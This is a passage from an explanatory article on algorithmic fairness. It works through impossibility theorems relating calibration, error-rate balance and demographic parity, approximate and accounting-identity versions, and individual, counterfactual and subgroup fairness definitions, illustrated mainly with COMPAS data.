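The proof for separation and sufficiency reuses the argument for calibrated scores. If a score satisfies both definitions, replacing each value s with f(s) makes it calibrated within groups. The new score still satisfies separation, because relabeling scores the same way for everyone cannot introduce a difference between groups. Its averages among people with and without the outcome are therefore equal across groups, so by Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, the new score must be 1 for everyone with the outcome and 0 for everyone else. The original score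 may have used different values, but it must also have perfectly separated people with the outcome from people without it.

The restriction to two outcomes matters because an imperfect predictor can satisfy both separation and sufficiency when more outcomes are possible. Benger and Ligett give an example with eight outcomes in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person tosses a coin three times, and the outcome is the exact sequence of heads and tails. The coin lands heads half the time in one group and a quarter of the time in the other. The predictor reports only the number of heads.

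The sequence determines the number of heads regardless of the person's group, so separation holds. Among people with two heads, the three possible sequences are equally likely in both groups, so sufficiency holds too. The predictor still does not identify which of the three sequences occurred. The example is a special case because the details that the predictor leaves out are unrelated to group membership. It does not extend to predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone will be arrested or repay a loan.

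### Conclusions that do not follow

These proofs contain no moral premises, so they cannot show on their own that a system is unjust. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a definition, though they conclude that people can object to almost any risk score as biased on natural grounds. Because even the best achievable score would fail some fairness test, failing one is weaker evidence that a system is unjust. A critic of COMPAS must therefore also argue that unequal error rates are the failure that matters.

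The theorems do not vindicate Northpointe either. They show that a score with equal PPV had to have unequal error rates in Broward County, but not that equal PPV was the right goal or that using the score was better than not using it.

The theorems also do not show that the groups really behave differently. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about where the outcome labels come from, so their proofs hold even if the labels are wrong. Suppose half of each group commits a new crime, but police arrest 90% of the offenders in one group and 70% in the other. The definitions conflict when applied to arrests, where the base rates are 45% and 35%, but the theorem does not rule out satisfying them all for the crimes themselves, where the base rates are equal. Chouldechova warns that tests of fairness may mislead if the chance of being caught differs between groups, and cites FBI statistics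 from 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

The exact theorems require some gap between groups, but it can be small. A one-point difference in base rates requires a much smaller gap than a twelve-point difference. With a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 35% in both groups, base rates of 51.4% and 50.4% require false positive rates of about 44% and 42%. Better prediction also reduces the gap. If the PPV were 90% and the FNR 10%, the original COMPAS base rates would require false positive rates of about 11% and 7%, a gap of 4 points instead of 17. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem to measure the size of violations of the fairness definitions.

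## How much conflict remains when the definitions need only hold roughly?

Few people would object to a risk score because its false positive rates differed between groups by half a percentage point. If a score could come that close to meeting every definition, the exact theorems would matter little in practice. The smallest possible gaps depend on the base rates, how well the score predicts, and which definitions it has to meet.

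### Approximate versions of the theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version of their theorem that allows proportional errors. Choose a tolerance ε. At each score, the number of people with the outcome may differ by a proportion ε from the number that the score implies. The groups' average scores, among people with the outcome and among people without it, may also differ by a proportion ε. If a score meets all three conditions this loosely, then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or people with the outcome average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

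f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

This function goes to zero as ε does, but slowly. At a tolerance of 5% it is about 0.32, so the theorem places no restriction on groups whose base rates differ by less than 32 percentage points. The gap in Broward County was 12 points, so the theorem starts to restrict scores there only when the tolerance falls to about 1.2%. At that tolerance, reoffenders' average score must be at least 0.88.

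The bound is loose, but the conflict itself is not so mild. Matsui Smola and Smola derive a tighter result, which takes a simple form for scores that are calibrated within groups. Let y and x be the average scores of people with and without the outcome in group a, and let d₁ and d₀ be the amounts by which these averages exceed those in group b. Then

p_b·d₁ + (1 − p_b)·d₀ = (p_a − p_b) × [1 − (y − x)].

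The left side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps. Suppose Black reoffenders score 0.15 higher on average than Black non-reoffenders, which is plausible for a score about as predictive as COMPAS. The balance gaps must then average 0.12 × 0.85, or about 10 points. For that average to fall to 5 points, the difference in average score between reoffenders and non-reoffenders would have to be at least 0.58.

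It is much easier to come close to satisfying both independence and separation when prediction is poor. If two groups have the same error rates, the gap between the shares flagged equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). COMPAS had an overall FNR of 34.6% and FPR of 35.2%. A score with those rates in each group would flag 50.7% of Black defendants and 47.0% of white defendants, a gap of under 4 points, whereas the actual gap was 24 points. With perfect prediction, the gap would equal the 12-point difference in base rates. Better prediction therefore worsens the conflict between separation and independence, although it eases the one between separation and sufficiency.

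### An accounting identity for unfairness

Hadi Elzayn and Jacob Goldin combine the calibration and balance gaps into one total in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (January 2026). They assume that the score is globally calibrated, meaning that among all people with a score of s, both groups together, a share s have the outcome. The score may still be miscalibrated within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome,

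weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = MSE × [P(G = a | Y = 1) − P(G = a | Y = 0)].

Miscalibration is how much more often the outcome occurs in group a than in group b among people with the same score. Imbalance is how much higher group a's average score is among people with the same outcome. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (Y − S)². The bracket is group a's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal. If every gap on the left is zero, the MSE or the bracket must also be zero, which is Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem again.

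The proof splits a covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together, into parts. Let V be the variance of Y and B the bracketed expression above.

1. The covariance between outcome and group is V × B. Part of it remains among people with the same score, and this part is the weighted miscalibration. Because the score is globally calibrated, the rest equals the covariance between score and group.
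2. Part of the covariance between score and group remains among people with the same outcome, and this part is the weighted imbalance. The rest is V × B × (y − x), where y and x are now the averages for both groups together.
3. Miscalibration and imbalance therefore add up to V × B × [1 − (y − x)]. For a globally calibrated score, V × [1 − (y − x)] is the MSE.

The identity also covers yes-or-no decisions. Give every flagged person the overall PPV as a score and everyone else the overall FOR. For COMPAS these are 0.619 and 0.318, with an MSE of 0.2262. Black defendants made up 66.3% of reoffenders and 54.7% of non-reoffenders, so the total is 0.2262 × 0.1163, or 0.0263. It divides among four gaps:

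| Gap, Black minus white | Size | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 3.8 points | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| FOR | 6.1 points | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| True positive rate | 19.7 points | 0.031 | 0.0062 |
| FPR | 21.4 points | 0.040 | 0.0085 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

The gaps in PPV and FOR contribute 0.0116, and the gaps in error rates contribute 0.0147. The weight on each gap depends on how many people the gap concerns and how evenly those people are split between the groups. If group a makes up a share q of them, the weight includes the factor q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half and zero when only one group is present. The error-rate weights also include the difference between the overall PPV and FOR, about 0.30, because being flagged raises a person's score by that much. The weights come from the algebra and don't measure how much each gap matters to anyone.

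Suppose COMPAS had the same overall counts of true and false positives and negatives, but equal error rates in the two groups. The MSE and the total would stay the same, so the whole 0.0263 would have to come from PPV and FOR. The PPV gap would grow from 4 points to about 12, and the FOR gap from 6 to about 10.

The gaps have signs, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other. A score that overstates Black defendants' risk in the low range and understates it in the high range could have a weighted miscalibration of zero. But if we ignore the signs and add up the weighted sizes of the gaps, the sum is at least as large as the total the identity implies.

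A developer usually cannot change the base rates, so the way to shrink the total is to improve accuracy. Accuracy here is measured by the MSE of the score, which may not change with the percentage of correct decisions. Halving the MSE halves the total. Elzayn and Goldin therefore describe accuracy and fairness as complements in yes-or-no prediction, though a particular fairness criterion can still conflict with accuracy.

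They tested this on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, covering census incomes, German credit and bank marketing. In the first experiment, they trained four kinds of model with more and more input features. As the MSE fell, measured unfairness fell along the predicted line. Since the identity is algebraic, this mainly confirms that the estimates behave well in finite samples. In the second, more informative experiment, they applied repair methods from two widely used software libraries, as well as a model that they penalized for imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and they often lowered accuracy, which raised the total. On COMPAS, penalizing imbalance among reoffenders reversed the sign of the imbalance among non-reoffenders.

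### What small tolerances allow

Bell, Bynum and colleagues are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). They argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and that a gap in false positive rates of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They then look for every combination of rates that meets three fairness criteria within a chosen tolerance.

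Their simplest case requires similar FPR, FNR and accuracy. Exact equality on all three is possible with different base rates, but only if the FPR and the FNR are the same number. If each gap between groups may be as large as t, rearranging their formula shows that the FPR and the FNR within a group may differ by up to

2t / |p_a − p_b|.

With the COMPAS base rates, a tolerance of 1 point allows the two error rates to differ by about 17 points. A tolerance of 5 points allows them to differ by about 83 points, so it rules out almost nothing.

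Replacing accuracy with PPV gives the combination of criteria in Chouldechova's theorem. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for this case and explored it by computer. They report large sets of models that satisfy all three criteria within a small margin of error, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. These models were more common when the decision-maker could select fewer people, for example when a lender had only a small number of loans to give.

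The COMPAS counts allow a rough check. The following hypothetical score has an overall accuracy of 64%, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap | Gap for COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 38% | 32% | 6 points | 21 points |
| FNR | 38% | 32% | 6 points | 20 points |
| PPV | 63% | 58% | 6 points | 4 points |
| FOR | 39% | 24% | 16 points | 6 points |

Six points on each of the three criteria is far better than COMPAS's result. But the accounting identity still holds, and its total for this score is about 0.0265. The error-rate gaps nearly cancel, because Black defendants have both the higher false positive rate and the lower true positive rate. Most of the total therefore comes from the gap in the false omission rate, which is not one of the three criteria. Someone who wants low-risk labels to mean the same thing for both groups would find this score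 worse than COMPAS.

Such a model may also be impossible to build, even though the arithmetic allows it. It would have to predict white defendants' behavior better than COMPAS did, with false negative and false positive rates of 32% each instead of 48% and 23%. Whether the available data permit that has to be tested, so results on real datasets matter more than the size of the feasible region.

### Calibration with one equal error rate

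Another option is to keep calibration exact and equalize only one error rate, as Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) do in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They define a score's false positive rate as the average score of people without the outcome. To equalize it between groups, they take the group with the lower rate and replace a random share of its scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because the people chosen at random have the outcome at the base rate, but the replacement scores contain no information specific to the individuals who receive them.

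Suppose a score predicts much better than COMPAS, with reoffenders averaging 0.4 more than non-reoffenders in each group. Calibration then sets the average for non-reoffenders at 0.31 for Black defendants and 0.24 for white defendants. Replacing about 46% of white defendants' scores with 0.39 raises the average for white non-reoffenders to 0.31, but the replaced scores no longer distinguish between those defendants. The average for white reoffenders also falls from 0.64 to 0.53, while the average for Black reoffenders stays at 0.71, so the gap between Black and white reoffenders grows from 0.07 to 0.18.

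For weaker scores even this is impossible. If the average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders differ by 0.15, Black non-reoffenders average 0.44. Giving every white defendant the base rate as a score would raise the average for white non-reoffenders only to 0.39. Defrance and De Bie note that Pleiss and colleagues themselves considered such models to be of limited use.

As Elzayn and Goldin explain, *A possibility in algorithmic fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) reconciles calibration with equal error rates by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal FPRs and equal FNRs. The conflict remains for anyone who sees only the decision, because equal error rates still generally lead to unequal PPVs when base rates differ.

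### Combinations that can hold exactly

Defrance and De Bie asked which of the seven common criteria for yes-or-no predictions can hold exactly at the same time. They count a combination as possible if it works for a range of pairs of base rates, so it cannot depend on the base rates being equal. It must also let every cell of both confusion matrices take a range of values, so it cannot, for example, force the number of true positives to be zero.

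By this standard, every pair is possible, but only five of the 35 triples are, and no set of four is. This is largely because the two confusion matrices have four free numbers between them once the base rates are fixed, and each independent criterion removes one. Twelve sets are maximal, meaning that adding any other criterion makes them impossible: the five possible triples and the seven pairs that belong to none of those triples. Defrance and De Bie (2023) had already found twelve maximal sets in *Maximal Fairness*, where they call FOR parity "predictive equality".

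| Possible triple | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality | The decision carries no information about the outcome |
| Equal opportunity, predictive equality, overall accuracy equality | The FPR equals the FNR |
| Equal opportunity, predictive parity, treatment equality | Both kinds of error are proportional to the number of people with the outcome |
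| Predictive equality, FOR parity, treatment equality | Both kinds of error are proportional to the number of people without the outcome |
| Predictive parity, FOR parity, overall accuracy equality | Predictions are right equally often for flagged and unflagged people |

Four of the seven pairs combine demographic parity with predictive parity, FOR parity, overall accuracy equality or treatment equality. The other three are equal opportunity with FOR parity, predictive equality with predictive parity, and overall accuracy equality with treatment equality.

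The last triple in the table should appeal to Northpointe, since it includes both halves of sufficiency as well as equal accuracy. If a share q of a group is flagged, the group's accuracy is q × PPV + (1 − q) × (1 − FOR). When the groups have the same PPV and FOR but different values of q, their accuracy can be equal only if PPV = 1 − FOR. Let the PPV be 65% and the FOR 35%, so that accuracy is 65% in both groups, about the same as for COMPAS. The base rate must satisfy

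p = q × 0.65 + (1 − q) × 0.35.

This gives q = 55% for Black defendants and 15% for white defendants. The false positive rates are 39% and 8%, and the false negative rates are 31% and 76%. Every criterion in the triple holds exactly, but the disparity ProPublica reported is much worse than with COMPAS. The total in the accounting identity is again about 0.0265, but all of it now comes from error rates.

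"Possible" is therefore a weak standard. It includes the first triple, which only an essentially random classifier can satisfy, and combinations that cap performance for one group. For example, Defrance and De Bie considered predictive equality and predictive parity, which both concern false positives, the most interesting criteria for COMPAS. At the original base rates, a score that satisfies both and produces any false positives could flag at most 61% of Black reoffenders, however good the data.

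### Outcomes with more than two values

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, as in the eight-outcome example from Benger and Ligett. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case with a continuous outcome, Y, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The only available information is whether Y is above one half, so the best prediction is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. Group a makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, membership is unrelated to Y.

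The average outcome is 0.70 in group a and 0.30 in group b, and the predictions are imperfect. The score is still calibrated within groups, because in both groups people with a prediction of 0.25 have an average outcome of 0.25, and people with a prediction of 0.75 have an average outcome of 0.75. The score is also balanced, because people with the same outcome are in the same half and receive the same prediction.

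In the general form of the identity, the total is the covariance between group a's share at each level of the outcome and the average prediction error at that level. Here the errors range from −0.25 to +0.25 within each half and average zero, while the group's share is constant within each half, so the covariance is zero even though the MSE is not. A yes-or-no outcome has only two levels, so errors cannot cancel in this way.

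Turning the same quantity into a yes-or-no outcome can bring the conflict back. Suppose the outcome is whether Y exceeds 0.4. Everyone in the upper half has this outcome, and so do 20% of people in the lower half, so the calibrated scores are 1 and 0.2. The average score among people with the outcome is 0.98 in group a but 0.49 in group b.

This exception is probably rare in practice. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility still holds if group a's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. Their example fails the second condition because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at a single point. An imperfect ordinary linear regression on normally distributed data would meet that condition, because the average prediction rises by less than one unit for each unit of the outcome.

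### Whether a longer checklist could certify fairness

Each combination so far has left out some criterion. Adding more criteria would not be enough to certify fairness, because Matsui Smola and Smola proved in May 2026 that no finite list can do so, even when base rates are equal.

In their framework, a criterion requires the average of some function of a person's data to be the same in both groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for flagged people and 0 for everyone else. They represent each group's data as a vector. Let δ be the difference between the two vectors, which is nonzero whenever the groups' data have different distributions. Each criterion corresponds to a direction, and it holds if that direction is at right angles to δ. Even if every criterion on the list holds, the criterion corresponding to the direction of δ fails, because a nonzero vector is not at right angles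 to itself.

Two groups can match on every criterion in a list and still differ. Suppose that in one group, 25% of people have no prior arrests, 50% have one and 25% have two, while in the other the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The average is one arrest in both groups, so comparing only averages shows no difference, although the share with no arrests differs by 15 percentage points. Adding that share to the list would reveal the difference in this case, but not in every case with more possible values. In general, m criteria impose m equations on the shares, and the requirement that the shares add up to 100% imposes one more. With m + 2 possible values, it is always possible to change the shares and still satisfy all the equations.

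The theorem shows that a finite list of criteria cannot certify that two groups have the same distribution of data. Concluding that the list cannot certify fairness requires the further premise that any remaining difference in the data is unfair. This premise seems too strong. If court files recorded eye color and the groups differed in it, a criterion comparing eye color would fail even if no decision depended on eye color. Equal distributions would not guarantee fairness. A rule that jailed everyone with a blue car would pass every such criterion if blue cars were equally common in both groups.

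Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge much of this. They write that whether a difference matters for a particular decision "depends on the application", and that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria. For a yes-or-no decision, comparing FPR and FNR across groups is enough to certify separation. COMPAS has ten possible scores, so comparing both error rates at its nine cut-offs would certify separation for the score too.

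The theorem matters more for scores that can take infinitely many values, because equal error rates at every threshold someone has checked do not guarantee equal rates at the thresholds in between. It also matters when developers reuse the same data for new decisions, since a difference that was irrelevant to the old decision may affect the new one. How much a list of criteria misses is partly an empirical question. Matsui Smola and Smola measured how much of the squared difference between groups remained after satisfying the most informative criteria. Reducing it to about 10% took two criteria on the COMPAS data, 12 on one set of census income data and 30 on another. However, these criteria are mathematical directions computed from the data, and they need not match any complaint that a defendant or a judge would recognize.

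## Do definitions based on individuals, causes or subgroups avoid the conflict?

A system can have equal error rates and equal predictive values in two groups and still treat particular people badly. Researchers have therefore proposed definitions that compare individuals, trace the causes of a prediction, or cover many smaller groups. None of these definitions can make the group criteria compatible, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to every score, no matter how it was built. A new definition might still give a good reason to drop one of the group criteria.

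### Leaving out the protected attribute

The simplest rule is that a system must not use the protected attribute as an input. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. COMPAS follows the rule for race, which its questionnaire does not ask about.

The rule fails because other data can reveal the attribute. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls such data redundant encodings. It cites a study that used the sexual preferences of men's male friends on Facebook to predict whether the men were interested in men, so deleting a man's own answer would not have hidden it. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighborhoods where residents are poor or people of color, uses addresses as a proxy for poverty or race. This can happen without the developer intending it, because a model trained to predict well will use whatever correlates with the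 outcome.

Leaving out the attribute can even create a disparity. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. A model that uses only the color of the car will overcharge them. A model that also uses race can remove the overcharge by adjusting for the group's preference for red cars. Similarly, including sex in the model could have helped the women in Broward County whose high COMPAS scores overstated their risk.

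### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness instead: people who are similar for the purposes of a task should get similar predictions. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, from 0 (alike in every way that matters for the task) to 1 (completely different). Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions for person x. The definition requires

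D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y,

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly the output can change as the input changes.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) uses a hiring example in which the distance depends partly on job experience. If it depended only on experience, and the largest difference between any two applicants were 20 years, applicants with 12 and 10 years would be 2/20, or 0.1, apart. Their chances of an interview could then differ by at most 10 percentage points. An employer who interviewed everyone with at least 11 years of experience and no one else would break this rule, because the first applicant would be certain of an interview and the second would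 have no chance. An employer who raised the chance by 5 percentage points per year of experience would satisfy it. Hard cut-offs, such as the one between COMPAS scores of 4 and 5, break the rule whenever the people just above and just below them count as similar.

Many decision rules can satisfy the condition, and giving everyone the same chance always does. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose whichever of these rules best serves its purposes. The decision-maker can find that rule by linear programming, a standard optimization method.

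#### The clash with demographic parity

Individual fairness can conflict with demographic parity when the groups differ in the traits used to measure the distance between people. In a case with the same proportions as Dwork and colleagues' example, a lender has 1,000 potential customers in two credit bands. The distance between two people is 0 if they are in the same band and 1 if they are not.

| | Minority | Majority |
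|---|---|---|
| Low credit band | 90 | 90 |
| High credit band | 10 | 810 |

If the lender advertises its better loan only to the high band, it satisfies individual fairness, but 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority see the offer. Now suppose people see it with probability p in the low band and q in the high band. Demographic parity requires

0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q,

which holds only if p = q. The lender can meet both definitions only by ignoring credit altogether.

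Dwork and colleagues also proved that such a gap can be at most the Earthmover distance between the groups. This is the least average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other's. Here 80% of the minority would have to move from the low band to the high one, a distance of 1, so the largest possible gap is 80 points.

"Fairness Through Awareness" suggests a compromise called fair affirmative action. The decision-maker guarantees demographic parity and treats similar people similarly within each group, but relaxes the similar-treatment requirement for pairs from different groups.

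#### Who sets the distance

The formula doesn't define who is similar to whom, and critics have concentrated on this gap. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) calls the meaning of "similar" the obvious question that the definition raises. In the hiring example, a woman who spent five years caring for children is 0.25 away from a man whose career is otherwise identical. An employer who considers those years irrelevant to the job would put the distance at zero. The two distances permit different decisions, and mathematics can't determine which distance is right.

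Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the distance is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. They also describe a view that existing credentials understate the potential of people who have had fewer resources. On this view, the strongest minority applicants count as similar to the strongest majority applicants, even if their credit scores are lower. If the lender in the example adopted such a distance, individual fairness would produce demographic parity instead of conflicting with it. Most of the moral question is therefore how to choose the distance, although making it public would at least let people argue about the choice.

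Even if everyone agreed on the principle, practical problems would remain. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that the right distance may not be a simple function of the data a developer holds, and that judgments about a sample of pairs cannot guarantee the condition for every pair. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) objects that the definition compares only similar people. The lender could send the low band a hostile message that drives customers away, losing 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, without violating individual fairness.

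### Comparing a person with their counterfactual self

Kusner and colleagues avoid choosing a distance between people by comparing each person with a hypothetical version of themselves. A predictor is counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Let X be the person's recorded features and U the background factors that nobody records and that group membership does not cause. The definition requires

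P(S_{G←a}(U) = s | X = x, G = a) = P(S_{G←b}(U) = s | X = x, G = a),

for every score s and all groups a and b. The subscript G←b means that we set the person's group to b and let everything that depends on it change accordingly.

To apply the definition, a developer needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable produces others. In the insurance example the causal graph is

G → X ← U → Y,

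where X is how strongly a driver prefers red cars, U is aggressiveness and Y is the cost of accidents. Suppose X = G + U, where G is 1 for the group that likes red cars and 0 for everyone else, and the expected cost is $100 × U. Take a driver with G = 1 and X = 4.

1. Infer the background factor: U = 4 − 1 = 3.
2. Change the attribute: set G to 0 and keep U at 3.
3. Recompute the features: X = 0 + 3 = 3.
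4. Compare the predictions. A premium of $100 × X falls from $400 to $300, so it is not counterfactually fair. A premium of $100 × (X − G) is $300 both times, so it is.

Of the two premiums, only the fair one uses race. When the data do not determine U exactly, the developer infers a range of probable values and compares the resulting distributions of predictions.

Kusner and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from admission test scores and college grades. They assumed that race and sex affect the test scores and both sets of grades. One of their counterfactually fair models inferred a hidden "knowledge" factor for each student. Another subtracted the part of each score that race and sex predicted and used what was left. These models had prediction errors (root mean squared error) of 0.929 and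 0.918, so they were slightly less accurate than an ordinary model with all the data (0.873) or one without race and sex (0.894). Kusner and colleagues tested whether the ordinary models were fair on data simulated from their own causal model. The test therefore shows how those models fail if the causal model is right, but it doesn't check whether the causal model is right.

Developers may not want to remove every effect of an attribute. Kusner and colleagues discuss a version of the 1970s admissions case at the University of California, Berkeley, in which women were rejected more often because they applied to more competitive courses. If we accept the choice of course as the applicant's own, a predictor may use it and only has to exclude the other effects of gender. A developer can apply this reasoning to each pathway in the causal graph, but someone still has to decide which pathways are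 legitimate. Blocking every pathway leads towards demographic parity, while allowing every pathway lets predictions differ as much as the outcomes do, which is closer to sufficiency.

### Can anyone justify the causal model?

One objection is that it makes no sense to change a person's race and hold everything else fixed. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, cite Kasirzadeh and Smart's argument that counterfactual fairness may depend on an "incoherent theory" of social categories. Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all together is not. For example, experimenters change one part of the bundle, the race an employer perceives, by putting different names on identical job applications.

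This reply works well for an employer reading a résumé, but it is less convincing for a defendant in Broward County. There the question is what the defendant's criminal record would have been if they had been of another race. Their neighborhood, schooling and contact with police might all have been different, and it isn't clear which of these the model should vary.

The other objection is that data cannot show whether the model is correct. Kusner and colleagues concede that counterfactual assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", even with data from experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, gives an example in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Suppose test results follow a bell curve in each of two groups, and a school scores applicants by how many standard deviations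 they are above their own group's average. Whether this is counterfactually fair depends on what each applicant would have scored in the other group, and so on the correlation between a person's results in the two situations. If the correlation is 1, an applicant who scores 1 would have scored 1 in the other group too, so the predictor is fair. If it is 0.5, they would have scored 0.5 on average, so it is not. No data can reveal the correlation, because nobody is ever observed in both situations.

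Silva responds by treating causal models as provisional and calculating the range of answers that the data allow. That seems reasonable for research, but it would be hard to use as a pass-or-fail standard, because two honest experts could reach opposite verdicts on the same predictor.

### How counterfactual fairness relates to the group definitions

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness achieves little more than demographic parity. Their first result is that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. In the basic version, the prediction depends only on background factors whose distribution is assumed to be the same in every group, so the predictions also have the same distribution in every group. Silva accepts this for the basic version but not for extensions, such as the one that allows group membership to affect the prediction through some causal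 pathways.

The converse, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, is more disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, label its output a "background factor", and define a new predictor that outputs this factor. Changing someone's group in this model does not change the factor, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. Silva objects that labeling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. The school in Silva's example satisfies demographic parity, because scores have the same distribution in both groups, but it is counterfactually fair only if the correlation is 1.

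The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter note that Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, had already shown that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed, whereas they consider a developer who is free to choose the model. Silva is right about the definition, but Rosenblatt and Witter identify a weakness in its use. If a regulator can't test the causal model, a company may be able to pick one under which its existing predictor satisfies the definition.

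They also compared methods on the law school data. One very simple method finds each student's rank within their own group and gives them the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. Its error was 0.921, slightly lower than the 0.936 they measured for the hidden-knowledge model, and neither method's predictions differed detectably between groups. The model that subtracts the effects of race and sex had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions clearly differed between groups. Silva attributes such failures to a causal model that does not fit the data.

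Anthis and Veitch (2023) give a more general answer in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. Counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration, depending on the causal process that produced the data.

#### A further impossibility result

Kusner and colleagues thought that counterfactual fairness made the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant. They argue that if race is a cause of the recorded outcome, we should predict only the part of the outcome that race does not cause, rather than the outcome itself. That part has the same base rate in every group.

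In the earlier example, half the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but police arrest 90% of offenders in one group and 70% in the other. If group membership affects the chance of arrest but not the chance of committing a crime, a system that flagged exactly the future offenders would be counterfactually fair and would satisfy every group definition when measured against crimes. Measured against arrests, however, its PPV would be 90% in the first group and 70% in the second, and its false positive rates would be 9% and 23%.

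Defrance and De Bie report that Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, proved an impossibility theorem for counterfactual fairness. In some realistic circumstances, any algorithm that satisfies it must violate both equalized odds and predictive parity, the criteria on either side of the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. For the basic version of counterfactual fairness, the earlier proofs explain why. The predictions satisfy independence, and when base rates differ, independence conflicts with sufficiency and, for any informative prediction, with separation.

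Beigang considers ways to relax the definitions. One replaces counterfactual fairness with causal relevance fairness, a weaker criterion that Beigang considers closer to philosophical theories of discrimination. Another addresses the older conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity by matching people from different groups who are alike in chosen respects. If Black and white defendants with the same age and record reoffend at the same rate, the matched groups have equal base rates and the conflict disappears. But as with conditional statistical parity, the result depends on the chosen factors, and a factor such as the number of prior arrests may itself reflect unequal policing.

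Kusner and colleagues' argument is persuasive when the recorded outcome is wrong, as in the arrest example. It is weaker when group membership affects something that matters to the person. Silva describes a business owner whose customers' prejudice raises the risk that the business will fail. A counterfactually fair lender ignores this extra risk, but the owner may still end up in debt. Silva suggests spreading the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks, which no definition of fair prediction can do by itself.

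### Fairness to combinations of groups

A system can satisfy a group definition of fairness for race and for gender separately but violate it for combinations of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that, given four groups of equal size, flags all Black men and all white women and nobody else.

| | Men | Women | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
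| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 50% | |

An audit by race or gender alone finds no difference. If half of each group has the outcome, false positive rates are also equal across races and across genders, even though they are 100% for Black men and 0% for Black women. Such disparities can arise unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common repair methods often removed differences between the main groups but left substantial gaps between their intersections.

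No imperfect system can be fair to every possible subgroup, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues instead require fairness for a large collection of groups defined by simple rules over the protected attributes. They multiply each group's gap by its share of the population and keep the result below a limit, which gives small groups much weaker protection. A limit of 0.005 allows a gap of 1 percentage point for a group that makes up half the population, but 50 points for one that makes up 1%.

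This leniency has a statistical reason. With only 50 people in a group, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. Ferrara found that standard audits often flag differences between small intersectional groups that are only noise, while missing substantial ones between large groups. Ferrara's alternative adapts the test to the size of the group and identifies a "no-power zone", where a group has too few people for the test to detect unfairness, so finding none is not evidence that the group is treated fairly.

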